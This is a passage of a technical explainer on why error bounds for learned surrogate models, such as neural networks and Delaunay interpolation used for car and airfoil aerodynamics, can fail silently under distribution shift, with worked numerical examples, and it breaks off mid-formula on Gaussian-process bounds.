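# Why prediction error bounds for learned models fail silently under distribution shift, and how to detect it

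## What an error bound promises and how it can fail without warning

An error bound is a number that the true error of a prediction should not exceed. Engineers and scientists increasingly get their predictions from learned models, which fit a rule to past examples and apply it to new inputs. They cannot tell from a prediction alone whether it is good enough to act on, so they use the bound to judge. But every bound depends on assumptions that new inputs can violate. The bound may then stay small while the true error grows. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and check a model and the data it receives in use.

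A carmaker can compute the airflow around a new body shape from the equations of fluid motion, but one detailed simulation can take hours or days on a large computing cluster, according to *A Mixture of Experts Gating Network for Enhanced Surrogate Modeling* (2025). A neural network trained on earlier simulations predicts the airflow in seconds or milliseconds. Engineers call such a fast substitute a surrogate. They use it to avoid running the simulation, so for most shapes nobody finds out how wrong the surrogate was.

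In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (CAE stands for computer-aided engineering), Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) built surrogates of this sort at NVIDIA. They trained the models on 3,252 Fastbacks, cars whose roof slopes down to the tail in one line, and tested them on Notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and Estatebacks, which are boxier, like station wagons. A second experiment used airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. The air met the wing at angles between −2.48 and 12.45 degrees in the training data, and at angles up to about 2.5 degrees beyond either end of that range in the test data.

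Every prediction came with a standard deviation, an estimate of the typical size of its error. The team rescaled these standard deviations to match the actual errors on 159 airfoil cases from the familiar range of angles. Beyond that range, the errors of one model, a Gaussian process, were about 4.7 times the estimated size (as a root-mean-square ratio, where 1 is correct). A Gaussian process is a statistical method that derives part of its uncertainty from distance to the training data. The rescaling was calculated correctly, but it did not fit angles beyond the familiar range.

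"Error" here means the difference between the surrogate's prediction and the simulation's result. The simulation can also differ from a real car on the road. *CarBench* (2025), a comparison of surrogates for car aerodynamics, treats that difference as a separate error that its figures do not include.

### Three kinds of promise

An error bound has the form "if certain assumptions hold, then |f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ u(x)", where f is the true function (in the running case, the simulation), f̂ is the surrogate, x is an input and u(x) is the bound on the error. Bounds differ in their assumptions and in how firmly the inequality follows from them.

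A worst-case bound covers every function in an assumed class. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, consider all functions in the class that agree with the training data and look for the largest error any of them would produce. Their class consists of functions with a known Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's output can change per unit of distance in its input. In the simplest version, the surrogate f̂ reproduces its training outputs. If neither f̂ nor the true function f changes faster than L, and the noise in the training data never exceeds ε, then the error at x is at most 2L · d(x) + ε, where d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest training input. The bound is not probabilistic, so a single violation, meaning a true error larger than the bound, proves that one of the assumptions was false.

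A statistical interval allows some errors to exceed the bound but limits how often this happens. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the data that set the interval's width, the error is at most u(x) with probability at least 1 − α, for instance 95%. Conformal prediction is a standard method for building such intervals, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the method's guarantee is an average over the whole distribution of data sets and test cases. If one car in twenty is an Estateback, a 95% interval may therefore miss on every Estateback and still meet the guarantee.

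A heuristic score s(x) ranks predictions, so those with higher scores should tend to have larger errors, but it doesn't limit how large the errors can be. To turn the score into a bound, u(x) = c · s(x), someone has to choose a multiplier c. The bound then holds if errors on future inputs stay below c times the score, as they did on past inputs, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

An uncertainty score can rank predictions well by error even when the intervals built from it have the wrong width. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) describes a surrogate model that predicts how fast an instability grows in a fusion plasma, and uses the disagreement among five separately trained networks as its uncertainty score. The score sorted the cases well, with an average error of 3.1 per second in the quarter with the least disagreement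 and 18.3 per second in the quarter with the most. The intervals built from the same disagreement widened for unfamiliar plasmas, as they should, but were still too narrow for the plasma states farthest from the training data.

In practice, a worst-case bound can become an estimate. In *Leveraging Interpolation Models and Error Bounds for Verifiable Scientific Machine Learning*, Chang, Gillette and Maulik (2024) began with a worst-case formula for interpolating between data points. They found it often too pessimistic for real problems, so they replaced its worst-case constants with local estimates. They acknowledge that true errors can exceed the result. A user who receives only the final number cannot tell whether it is a worst-case bound or an estimate.

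### What training data cannot confirm

The assumptions concern things nobody has observed, either the true function between and beyond the training points or cases that have not arrived yet. *Control of nonlinear systems* (Novara and Milanese, 2014) explains how data can test an assumed Lipschitz constant. If no function both respects the constant and passes close enough to all the data, the data have refuted the assumption. If such functions exist, the data are consistent with the assumption but cannot confirm it.

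For example, suppose the training inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each output equals its input. A straight line fits perfectly, and no two points give a slope above 1. With L = 1 and no noise, the simple bound at x = 1.5 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1. Now suppose the true function follows the same line except for a narrow spike that reaches 6 at x = 1.5. It still passes through all four points, so checking the surrogate against them cannot reveal the spike. At x = 1.5 the surrogate predicts 1.5, so its error is 4.5, while the bound gives a maximum of 1.

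Ataei and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if L is an upper limit for the true function, and that in practice they estimate L from the training data.

Held-out cases can show that a statistical interval has the right width for similar cases, but not whether next year's designs will be similar, because those designs haven't been observed yet.

### How the data can change

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies distribution shifts by whether they change P(X), how often each input occurs, or P(Y|X), how likely each outcome is for a given input.

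Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Going from Fastbacks to Estatebacks is an example, since the same equations govern the airflow around both.

Under concept shift (or concept drift), the relation P(Y|X) changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of an article that can be local news for one newspaper and world news for another, depending on where each newspaper is. The car surrogate would undergo concept shift if the engineers raised the wind speed in their simulations but the surrogate still received only the shape as input, because the correct answer for an identical car would then be different.

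A worst-case bound with a valid L still holds under covariate shift because it covers every input, though it loosens as d(x) increases. Concept shift invalidates the bound because the training outputs came from a function that no longer applies. A statistical interval can lose its guarantee under either shift. Concept shift need not change the inputs, so a warning computed from inputs alone cannot be relied on to detect it.

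Something like this seems to have happened with a surrogate for microfluidics, the handling of tiny amounts of liquid on a chip. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) records a failure in which every row of test data lay inside the training range of each input variable, so a range check would have passed all of it. The paper treats the failure as a case of a changed relation and an unobserved state. The ranges alone do not establish this, since a row can sit inside every range and still be an unusual combination of values.

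### Silent failure

A violation does less harm if something warns the user. An engineer who sees a warning can discard the surrogate's prediction and run the full simulation for that one car. So it is worth recording, for each prediction, both whether the bound held and whether the user got a warning.

| | No flag | Flag raised |
|---|---|---|
| **Bound held** | Normal use | False alarm: an unnecessary simulation |
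| **Bound violated** | **Silent failure** | Caught failure: the simulation replaces the prediction |

The table adapts a scheme for image classifiers from *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* by Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022). They define a failure as a wrong label rather than a broken bound. Their two defences against silent failure are making fewer errors and detecting the errors that remain.

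In daily use, the engineer knows only the column, which shows whether a prediction was flagged. Normal use and silent failure look the same until somebody runs the simulation. Flagging every prediction would empty the silent-failure cell, but the engineer would then have to simulate every car. A low count in that cell therefore means little without the count of false alarms.

The error bound and the warning that an input is unfamiliar often come from the same number. Tangsali and colleagues use the predicted standard deviation to set the width of their intervals, and its average over the car's surface to pick out unfamiliar cars. This avoids computing a second quantity, but if the standard deviation is too small on a new shape, the interval will be too narrow and the car probably won't be flagged.

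*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) tested a range of confidence scores on four biomedical tasks under many kinds of shift, and none of the scores reliably prevented silent failures.

### Signals that grow with distance

Many proposed warnings rest on the idea that a model deserves less trust the farther an input is from its training data. A signal is distance-based, or distance-aware, if it grows with the input's distance from the nearest training data. The bound 2L · d(x) + ε has this property by construction.

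Many common uncertainty signals do not measure how far an input is from the training data. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* that an ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes. An input unlike anything in the training set can lie far from that boundary and receive very high confidence. Disagreement among several networks is also computed without comparing the input to the training inputs.

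The distance is appealing partly because it is available before anyone knows the true outcome, and because the user can look up the nearest training example and see how different it is. There is also a theoretical argument for it. Liu and colleagues observe that data from one region of inputs imply nothing certain about another region, where the model could be completely wrong. They then work out which strategy does best in the worst case. For a classifier, it is to use the model's prediction inside the training region and give all answers equal probability outside it, which requires a way to tell whether an input is inside or outside.

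The raw distance between two simulation inputs means little, though. A simulation describes a car's surface as a mesh of many points, and two meshes may not even have the same number of points. A neural network provides another space in which to measure distance. Liu and colleagues describe a network as a hidden mapping, which turns the raw input into a list of numbers, followed by an output layer, which turns that list into a prediction. The hidden mapping is the encoder, the numbers are features, and the space they lie in is the latent space. Chang and colleagues, for example, predict the ratio of lift to drag from pictures of airfoils by interpolating in a latent space. Distances there depend entirely on the encoder, so the measured distance is small if the encoder gives an unfamiliar shape features similar to those of familiar ones.

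A distance-based signal is also defined without reference to the error, so it can grow steadily with distance and still be ten times too small everywhere. To be useful, it must not only respond when the inputs shift but also increase as much as the error does.

The NVIDIA experiments show that the answers can differ. On Notchbacks, the distance-based part of the Gaussian process's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.452. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case (here a Notchback) above a random negative one (a Fastback), so 0.5 is chance. The signal therefore did not respond to the new body style, but this did little harm because pressure errors rose by only about 5%. On the airfoils, the same kind of signal did respond, with an AUROC of 0.914 for the unfamiliar angles, but its growth factor was only about 0.7 times that of the error.

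A signal can also flag a shift that causes no errors. If a classifier correctly labels an ape of a breed that was missing from its training photographs, a flag on that picture is a false alarm. Out-of-distribution detection scores inputs by how likely they are to come from a different distribution. Jaeger and colleagues criticise research in this field for testing whether methods recognise unfamiliar inputs when the stated purpose is to catch wrong predictions. When they compared methods from several fields on classification failures, the best overall was a simple baseline, the network's own highest class probability, which does not use distance to the training data.

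## How a bound is computed from nearby training points

The simple bound 2L · d(x) + ε follows from the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Let x₁ be the training input nearest to x. The route from the true value f(x) to the prediction f̂(x) can go through the two values at x₁:

|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x₁)| + |f(x₁) − f̂(x₁)| + |f̂(x₁) − f̂(x)|

≤ L · d(x) + ε + L · d(x) = 2L · d(x) + ε

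Neither function changes faster than L, so each can change by at most L · d(x) between x₁ and x. At x₁, the surrogate reproduces the recorded output, which differs from the true value by at most the noise ε.

The factor of 2 covers the case in which the true function and the surrogate change in opposite directions. *Full error analysis for the training of deep neural networks* (2019) proves the noise-free version for one surrogate, the lowest function that passes through the data without exceeding the slope L. If the true function is the highest such function, the two can separate at a rate of 2L. A surrogate that copies the nearest training output doesn't change between x₁ and x, so its bound is only L · d(x) + ε.

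A trained network rarely matches its training outputs exactly, and its slope limit need not equal that of the true function. The bound in *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) allows for both. It adds the two slope limits, multiplies the sum by the distance to the training point, and then adds the noise and the network's remaining error at that point. An engineer can control the network's slope limit. Ataei and colleagues, for example, rescale each layer's weights so that the layer cannot stretch distances by more than a chosen factor.

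*Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) points out that bounds of this kind use nothing specific to neural networks. They apply to almost any surrogate, but they ignore most of the available information. The simple bound uses only one training point, even when others surround the new input, and it is the same for a smooth function and a jagged one with the same maximum slope.

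### Delaunay interpolation

Suppose an engineer describes each car by just two numbers, roof angle and height, and wants to predict its drag. Each simulated car is then a dot on a plane with a drag value attached. The engineer can join the dots into triangles, find the triangle around a new car, and take a weighted average of the drag values at its three corners. With d input numbers instead of two, the triangles become simplices, which are shapes with flat sides and d + 1 corners. In three dimensions a simplex is a tetrahedron. (From here on, d alone is the number of inputs, while d(x) is still a distance.)

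The same training points can form many different sets of triangles, which lead to different predictions. Delaunay triangulation chooses among them by the empty-sphere rule, which requires that no training point lie inside the sphere (a circle in two dimensions) through the corners of any simplex. Chang, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Multivariate Interpolation in Arbitrary Dimension*, list several reasons to prefer this choice. One is that, among all triangulations of the same points, it minimizes the size of the largest sphere needed to enclose a simplex.

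There are many ways to write a new input as a weighted average of training inputs without negative weights. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) uses the rule to show that, among these, the Delaunay weights minimize the weighted average squared distance from the new input to the training inputs. In this sense the method uses the closest training points that surround the new input.

**Finding the simplex.** The number of simplices grows exponentially with d, and *Computing the Delaunay Graph in High Dimensions* (Chang, 2026) puts the practical limit for a complete triangulation at about eight dimensions. But a single prediction needs only the simplex around the new input. A linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, can find it.

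*Locality Regularized Reconstruction* (2024) describes a construction that gives each training input an extra coordinate equal to its squared distance from the origin. This lifts the points onto a bowl-shaped surface. The construction then finds a plane that lies on or below every lifted point and is as high as possible at the new input. The plane touches d + 1 lifted points, which are the corners of the simplex.

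For a new input q, the program chooses a vector c and a number z to maximise c·q + z, subject to c·xᵢ + z ≤ |xᵢ|² for every training input xᵢ. These constraints are the empty-sphere rule in another form. Completing the square turns each one into |xᵢ − c/2|² ≥ z + |c|²/4, so xᵢ is not inside the sphere with centre c/2 and squared radius z + |c|²/4. The corners are the points where equality holds, so they lie on the sphere.

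DelaunaySparse, the program that Chang and colleagues used, finds the same simplex by walking from one simplex to the next. It starts at the training input nearest to q and builds a first simplex there, one corner at a time. If q lies outside that simplex, the program crosses a side that faces q into the neighbouring simplex, and it repeats this step until it reaches the simplex that contains q. The walk cannot return to a simplex it has left, because the squared distance from q to the centre of the current sphere, minus the sphere's squared radius, falls with every crossing. In tests, the number of crossings has grown roughly like d log d, but Chang treats this as an observation, not a guarantee.

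When training data lie on a regular grid, the Delaunay triangulation is not unique. The four corners of a grid square lie on one circle, so either diagonal gives a valid triangulation. If two opposite corners have the value 0 and the other two have the value 1, the prediction at the centre is 0 with one diagonal and 1 with the other. Standard linear-programming software can fail on such ties. DelaunaySparse, published as *ACM TOMS Algorithm 1012* (Chang, Watson and colleagues, 2020), checks for them and returns a valid simplex, but the choice of diagonal is still arbitrary. It returns the simplex's corners, which the user can inspect, and on request the prediction as well.

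**Weights and prediction.** Call the corners x₀, x₁, …, x_d. The weights w₀, …, w_d must add up to 1, and the weighted average of the corners must equal q. Only one set of weights meets both conditions, and a small system of linear equations gives it. The prediction is the same weighted average of the outputs:

f̂(q) = w₀ f(x₀) + w₁ f(x₁) + … + w_d f(x_d)

Inside the simplex no weight is negative, so the prediction always lies between the lowest and highest corner values, though it can still be inaccurate. *D-TINs for Track-Sampled Ice Sheet Surface Reconstruction from Satellite Altimetry Data* (2026) uses the method to predict ice sheet heights from satellite measurements, and warns that long triangles can still span rough terrain. If q lies outside the convex hull of the training data, no simplex contains it. DelaunaySparse then moves q to the nearest point of the hull, and the bound needs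 an extra term to account for the move.

### The bound for a simplex

Chang and colleagues start from this bound on the error of the interpolated value:

|f(q) − f̂(q)| ≤ γr²/2 + √d · γk²r/(2σ_d)

- r is the distance from q to the nearest corner of the simplex, x₀. This is often the nearest training input overall, but not always, because a closer training point can lie just across one of the simplex's sides.
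- γ limits how fast the slope of the true function can change. It is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, the vector of slopes in all d directions. A straight ramp has γ = 0 however steep it is.
- k is the length of the longest edge from x₀ to another corner.
- σ_d measures how well the edges spread out in different directions. Put the d edges from x₀ into a matrix as its columns. σ_d is the matrix's smallest singular value, the shortest length that the matrix can give to a vector of length 1. It is close to zero if the edges almost lie in a common plane or, for a triangle, along a common line.

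*Interpolation of Sparse High-Dimensional Data* (Lux, Watson and colleagues, 2020) gives the proof. It compares both functions with the tangent plane of f at x₀, the flat surface with the same value and slope as f at that point. Because the slope of f changes at a limited rate, f can differ from this plane by at most γr²/2, the curvature term, at a distance r from x₀.

The interpolant is flat too, but its slope may be wrong. Along each edge of the simplex from x₀, the interpolant and the true function agree at both ends, so their difference is zero there. Because the true function's slope can change only at a limited rate, too large a slope mismatch at x₀ would prevent the difference from returning to zero by the other end. The mismatch along the edge, multiplied by the edge's length, is therefore at most γk²/2. Combining all d edges limits the mismatch of the whole gradient to √d · γk²/(2σ_d),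 and multiplying this limit by the distance r gives the slope term.

σ_d appears in the denominator because the corner values reveal the function's slope only along the edges. If all the edges point in nearly the same direction, the interpolant can have almost the right slope along them and a badly wrong slope across them.

Lux and colleagues define γ for the gradient as a whole, whereas Chang and colleagues define it separately for each component. The componentwise value can be smaller by a factor of up to √d, so using it in the formula does not satisfy the proof's assumption.

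The bound also assumes exact training outputs. If each output may be off by up to ε, adding ε to the bound is enough inside the simplex, because a weighted average of errors of at most ε is also at most ε.

When simplices keep a reasonable shape, r, k and σ_d all shrink together as data become denser. Halving the spacing then divides the bound by four, while the simple Lipschitz bound only halves. But halving the spacing takes about 2^d times as many points. Lux and colleagues tested this on the function cos(|x|), increasing the number of training points to 8,192. The error fell steadily with two inputs, but with 20 inputs, going from 32 points to 8,192 made no visible difference, because the edges hardly got shorter and σ_d got smaller.

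### A worked example

Suppose three training inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the true function is f = x² + y², so the outputs are 0, 1 and 1. The circle through the three points contains no other training point, so the triangle satisfies the empty-sphere rule.

The query is (0.25, 0.25). Its weights are 0.5 for the corner at the origin and 0.25 for each of the other two corners, so the prediction is 0.5 · 0 + 0.25 · 1 + 0.25 · 1 = 0.5. The true value is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, so the error is 0.375.

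The gradient of f is (2x, 2y), which changes at a rate of exactly 2, so γ = 2. The nearest corner is the origin, at a distance r = √0.125 ≈ 0.354. The two edges from the origin are perpendicular and have length 1, so k = 1 and σ_d = 1. The curvature term is 0.125 and the slope term is √2 · 0.354 = 0.5, so the bound is 0.625, about 1.7 times the error.

The simple Lipschitz bound is much looser here. The steepest slope of f in the triangle is 2, so L = 2 and the bound is 2L · d(x) = 4 · 0.354 ≈ 1.41.

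An older result gives the error exactly. Waldron (1996), in *The error in linear interpolation at the vertices of a simplex*, proved that for q inside the simplex

|f(q) − f̂(q)| ≤ (M/2) · (R² − |q − c|²)

where c and R are the centre and radius of the sphere through the corners, and M is the largest second derivative of f in any direction (for a smooth function, the same as γ within the simplex). In the example, c = (0.5, 0.5), R² = 0.5 and |q − c|² = 0.125, which gives 0.375. The bound is sharp, meaning that no smaller bound can hold for all functions with the same M. Functions like x² + y² reach it at every point.

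Waldron's formula is correctly zero at every corner and does not contain σ_d. The expression R² − |q − c|² equals the weighted average of the squared distances from q to the corners, and the Delaunay weights minimize this average. The Delaunay simplex therefore has the smallest sharp bound of all simplices that contain q and have training points as corners.

The bound of Lux and colleagues is never smaller than Waldron's inside the simplex, but it also holds outside, where the flat surface extends beyond the corners. For the triangle above, their bound and the true error are both 1.5 at (−0.5, −0.5).

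### What thin simplices do

If the third corner moves from (0, 1) to (0, 0.1) and the query moves to (0.25, 0.025), the weights stay the same. The error falls to 0.189, but the bound rises to 3.62. The short edge has length 0.1, so σ_d is now 0.1, while k is still 1. The formula allows the same mismatch along both edges, although the true limit is a hundred times smaller along the short one, and then divides by 0.1.

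This looseness comes from the proof. For two inputs, Waldron cites a bound of Mh²/6 that holds for every triangle with longest side h, however thin. Here that bound is about 0.34.

A thin triangle can also cause a real error. With the third corner at (0.5, 0.1), just above the middle of the long side, and the query at (0.5, 0.05), the query is only 0.05 from a training point, yet the error is 0.128. The error is this large because the interpolant falls at a rate of 2.4 in the y direction, while the true function rises at a rate of at most 0.2. The bound is 0.133, only slightly larger than the error. In this case a small σ_d is a good reason for caution, and replacing it with a larger number would be a mistake.

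### From a worst-case bound to an estimate

For most functions nobody knows γ. Chang and colleagues make the bound usable by changing two of its constants.

They replace γ, the limit for the whole input region, with a local estimate γ̂, because a function may bend sharply in one place and hardly at all in another. The estimate is the largest divided difference they can form from the corners of the simplex. A divided difference estimates curvature from how the slope changes among three points. But a flat surface fits any d + 1 corner values exactly, so the corner values cannot show how much the function curves between them. In the worked example, the outputs 0, 1 and 1 could have come from the function x + y, which has no curvature.

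Chang and colleagues also replace the smallest singular value, σ_d, with the average of all the singular values, σ̂_d. The smallest value is right if the slope's error is largest in exactly the direction where the corners provide the least information, but they expect that this usually isn't the case.

Both changes go into a coarser version of the bound, which uses the largest diameter h of a simplex in place of r and one factor of k:

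γ̂h²/2 + √d · γ̂kh²/(2σ̂_d)

True errors can exceed this version of the bound, but Chang and colleagues found it more useful than the original for predicting those errors. The table shows how averaging the singular values and using h change the bound for the three triangles. It uses the correct γ = 2 throughout to isolate these effects.

| Third corner, query | True error | Original bound | Average singular value, r kept | Average singular value, h in place of r |
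|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), query (0.25, 0.25) | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 4.83 |
| (0, 0.1), query (0.25, 0.025) | 0.189 | 3.62 | 0.709 | 3.61 |
| (0.5, 0.1), query (0.5, 0.05) | 0.128 | 0.133 | **0.046** | 2.70 |

In the second row, averaging removes most of the excess. In the third, it makes the bound fail, because the true error is nearly three times the stated maximum. Using h restores a wide margin in every row and for any smooth function. Waldron's bound is γ/2 times an average squared distance from q to the corners, and no corner is farther than h from q, so the error inside a simplex is at most γh²/2. This is the first term of the relaxed formula if γ̂ is correct.

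So if the training outputs are exact and q is inside the hull, averaging the singular values cannot cause a violation of the formula with h, but a γ̂ that is too small can. It would have to be well below the true γ, because the second term is at least √d times the first. With five inputs, γ̂ would have to be less than about a third of γ.

Because of the relaxation, the bound doesn't shrink to zero as q approaches a training point, although the error does. For the original triangle, the relaxed bound is 13 times the true error even with the right γ.

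### Tests on functions with known errors

Chang and colleagues tested the relaxed formula on functions they could evaluate anywhere, so that they knew every error. They used five inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the function

f(x) = ½ · [ (1/d) Σ zⱼ² − Π cos(2πωzⱼ) ], with zⱼ = xⱼ − ½

With ω = 0 every cosine equals 1 and the function is a smooth bowl. With ω = 1 each cosine goes through two full periods across the range of its input, so the surface has many ripples. The team built training sets of 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 points, using a Sobol sequence to spread the points evenly over the region. They tested predictions inside the data at a random point at distance 0.1 from the centre, and predictions outside the data at a random point at distance 2, which with five inputs is nearly always outside the sampled region. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and averaged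 the results.

Inside the region covered by the training data, the bound was roughly 10 to 100 times as large as the error. Outside that region, it was at least 1,000 times as large. The average bound stayed above the average error for both functions and at every sample size. In the same tests, a Gaussian process's error estimate was sometimes far too small.

An average over five runs can hide a violation in one of them, but the bound overshoots the error by so much that a violation inside the data would have required a γ̂ far below its usual value. A bound this loose may not be useful, though. If a surrogate's drag prediction is off by 1% and the stated maximum error is 50%, the engineer will run the simulation anyway.

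The bound also did not improve as the training set grew. Chang and colleagues infer that a bound computed from part of a data set may be good enough for the whole. But the result may also show a weakness in the bound. Going from 256 to 16,384 points in five dimensions shortens the typical spacing by a factor of about 2.3, so the h² in the formula should shrink by a factor of about 5. If the bound stayed the same, something else in the formula must have grown to compensate, and the extra simulations do not tighten the bound.

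In another experiment, they fixed the number of training points at 8,192 and raised the number of inputs up to 20. The error levelled off, but the bound kept increasing.

They also tested badly scaled inputs by shrinking some coordinates much more than others. In the most extreme case with five inputs, the fifth coordinate shrank by a factor of nearly 800. This flattened the simplices and loosened the bound, but hardly changed the interpolation error. Rescaling the inputs to a common range made the bound about ten times smaller inside the data. An engineer who enters one length in millimetres and another in metres could make the bound much worse without making the predictions less accurate.

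### Using the bound to check a neural network

The proof above does not cover neural networks, which are the surrogates engineers mostly use. Chang and colleagues still use Delaunay interpolation to check networks, because ReLU networks, a common type, have a similar structure. The layers of a ReLU network take weighted sums and set negative results to zero, so the whole network is a piecewise linear function, made of flat pieces that join at creases. If training brings its error on the training data close to zero, the network becomes nearly a piecewise linear interpolant, as the Delaunay surface is.

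For each test problem, Chang and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 100 units and kept the one that did best on held-out data. On the synthetic functions, the networks and the Delaunay interpolant had similar errors. The interpolant needs no training or tuning, so it provides an independent standard. If a network does much worse than the interpolant on the same data, its training has probably gone wrong. If the two do about equally well, Chang and colleagues also use the Delaunay bound as a guide to the network's likely errors.

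They recommend the method for validation rather than as a replacement for the network. The method must keep the training data in memory and search for a simplex for every prediction, while a trained network computes a prediction almost instantly.

Similar average errors do not make the bound valid for the network. The proof requires a surface that is flat across the simplex and exact at every corner. A network's surface can crease inside a simplex, and its output between the corners can rise above all the corner values.

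The two methods can also differ in accuracy. When Lux and colleagues tested them on cos(|x|) with two inputs and exact outputs, the interpolant kept improving as they added data, while the network stopped improving at roughly 500 points. With 20 inputs, the network was more accurate on exact outputs and the interpolant was more accurate on noisy ones. On 5,562 credit card transactions with 28 input variables, the network's prediction was closer than the interpolant's to the true amount in 80% of cases.

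There is a simple way to get a bound that does apply to the network. Call its prediction g(q). By the triangle inequality,

|f(q) − g(q)| ≤ |f(q) − f̂(q)| + |f̂(q) − g(q)|

The Delaunay bound limits the first part on the right. The second part is the disagreement between the two predictions, which the engineer can compute without knowing the true value. Suppose a network predicts 0.3 at the query in the worked example. It disagrees with the interpolant by 0.2, so its error is at most 0.625 + 0.2 = 0.825. Its actual error is 0.175, less than half that of the interpolant, but its bound is larger. This bound holds for any network, but only if the Delaunay bound holds, which in practice depends on γ̂. When Chang and colleagues moved from synthetic functions to pictures of airfoils, some true errors exceeded the relaxed bound.

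## Smoothness constants guessed from the data

Every bound described so far contains a constant, L or γ, that limits how sharply the true function can change. Engineers rarely know it, so they estimate it from the training data. If the data are exact, the largest slope between any two training points may underestimate L but cannot overestimate it, because the true function is never steeper than L.

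How far the estimate falls below L depends on where the points lie. The function 10 cos x has L = 10. Evenly spaced points 0.25 apart give an estimate of at least 9.9. Points exactly 2π apart all have the same output, so the estimate is zero.

Noise has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. Two measurements of a flat function, taken 0.01 apart with errors of up to 0.1, can differ by 0.2, which gives an estimated slope of 20. An engineer who knows that each error is at most ε can subtract 2ε from the size of each difference before dividing by the distance, which again keeps the estimate at or below L.

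### A bump between the training points

The triangle from the worked example has corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the true function there was x² + y². Suppose the true function is really

x² + y² + 48xy(1 − x − y)

The new term is zero along all three edges, where x = 0, y = 0 or x + y = 1. The outputs at the corners are still 0, 1 and 1, so the prediction at (0.25, 0.25) is still 0.5, and the bound with γ = 2 is still 0.625. But the new term raises the true value at that point from 0.125 to 1.625, so the error is now 1.125, almost twice the bound.

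The correct γ for this function is about 114, which would make the bound about 35.6. The engineer can't infer that γ from the training data. Even if the engineer ran a thousand more simulations along the edges, every output would agree with x² + y². Only a simulation inside the triangle can reveal the bump. In a car, the bump could be a narrow range of rear-window angles at which the airflow separates from the body and the drag jumps.

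The relaxed formula of Chang and colleagues, which uses the simplex diameter h, gives a looser bound. With γ = 2, the bound is 4.83 for this triangle, so it would still hold for this bump. It would fail for a bump with 200 in place of 48, which produces an error of 5.875.

### Why a shift makes the estimate worse

A smoothness constant estimated from training data reflects only the region where those data lie. Suppose the true function is x², the training inputs range from 0 to 1, and the surrogate copies the output of the nearest training point. No slope in the data exceeds 2, so an engineer might set L = 2. At x = 3 the surrogate predicts 1, and the error bound is L · d(x) = 2 × 2 = 4. The true value is 9, so the error is 8. The distance term is correct, but the function's slope at x = 3 is 6, three times the L estimated from the training data.

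Similarly, a wing's lift rises almost linearly as the wing tilts further into the oncoming air, until the flow separates from the upper surface and the lift drops. A smoothness constant estimated from data at small angles is accurate for the linear part, but those data can't be used to predict the drop.

For a query outside the convex hull of the data, the bound of Chang and colleagues adds a term equal to L times the distance from the query to the hull. This term can dominate the bound far from the data, but L is usually estimated from points inside the hull.

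### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process looks quite different from these formulas, since it has no explicit L or γ. It starts from a kernel, a function κ(x, x′) that states how strongly the outputs at two inputs should be related. A common choice is

κ(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / (2ℓ²))

where ℓ is the length-scale. With a long length-scale, outputs stay similar over long distances, so the model expects a slowly varying function. With a short one, it expects rapid changes.

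Let y be the list of measured outputs, K the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, κ(x) the list of kernel values between a new input x and each training input, and λ the assumed noise variance. The prediction μ(x) and the posterior variance s²(x) are then

μ(x) = κ(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = κ(x, x) − κ(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ κ(x)

The square root s(x) is the posterior spread, which users read as the typical size of the error. The measured outputs y appear in the first formula but not in the second, so for a given kernel, the spread depends only on where the training points lie.

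The outputs do affect the spread indirectly, because users normally choose the length-scale ℓ, the noise level and the overall scale by maximum likelihood, picking the settings that make the measured outputs most probable. This choice can matter more than the distance to the data. At a distance of 0.1 from a single exact measurement, the spread is 0.47 if ℓ = 0.2 and 0.20 if ℓ = 0.5. The length-scale is therefore another smoothness constant guessed from the data. It also fails to reveal the hidden bump, because the three measured outputs are the same with or without the bump, and so are the fitted settings and the spread.

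In their tests with five inputs, Chang and colleagues fitted the length-scale by maximum likelihood and took two standard deviations on either side of the prediction as a 95% interval. This interval was fairly close to the actual error on the smooth bowl, but on the rippled function it was up to five orders of magnitude too small, at query points inside the data.

They attribute this to the function breaking the method's smoothness assumptions. However, the rippled function has derivatives of every order, so the more likely cause is how fast it ripples. The ripples repeat every 1 unit along each input, while neighbouring training points were typically 0.3 to 0.7 apart. Outside the data, the error on this function grew as the team added training points. In their experiment with 8,192 points and a growing number of inputs, the interval for this function was smaller than the error until the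 number of inputs reached about 18 for queries inside the data and about nine for queries outside.

The same tests included thin-plate splines, another interpolation method, whose approximate error bound contains a Lipschitz constant. This bound never fell below the error, but on the smooth bowl it was about five orders of magnitude too large. An engineer who didn't know how fast the function varies could not have told which of the two bounds to trust.

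### When the length-scale is too long

It is possible to turn the posterior spread into a bound with a proof. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, give one of the form

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β · s(x)

which holds at all inputs at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise in the data. The multiplier is

β = B + R · √( ln det(K + λ̄I) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

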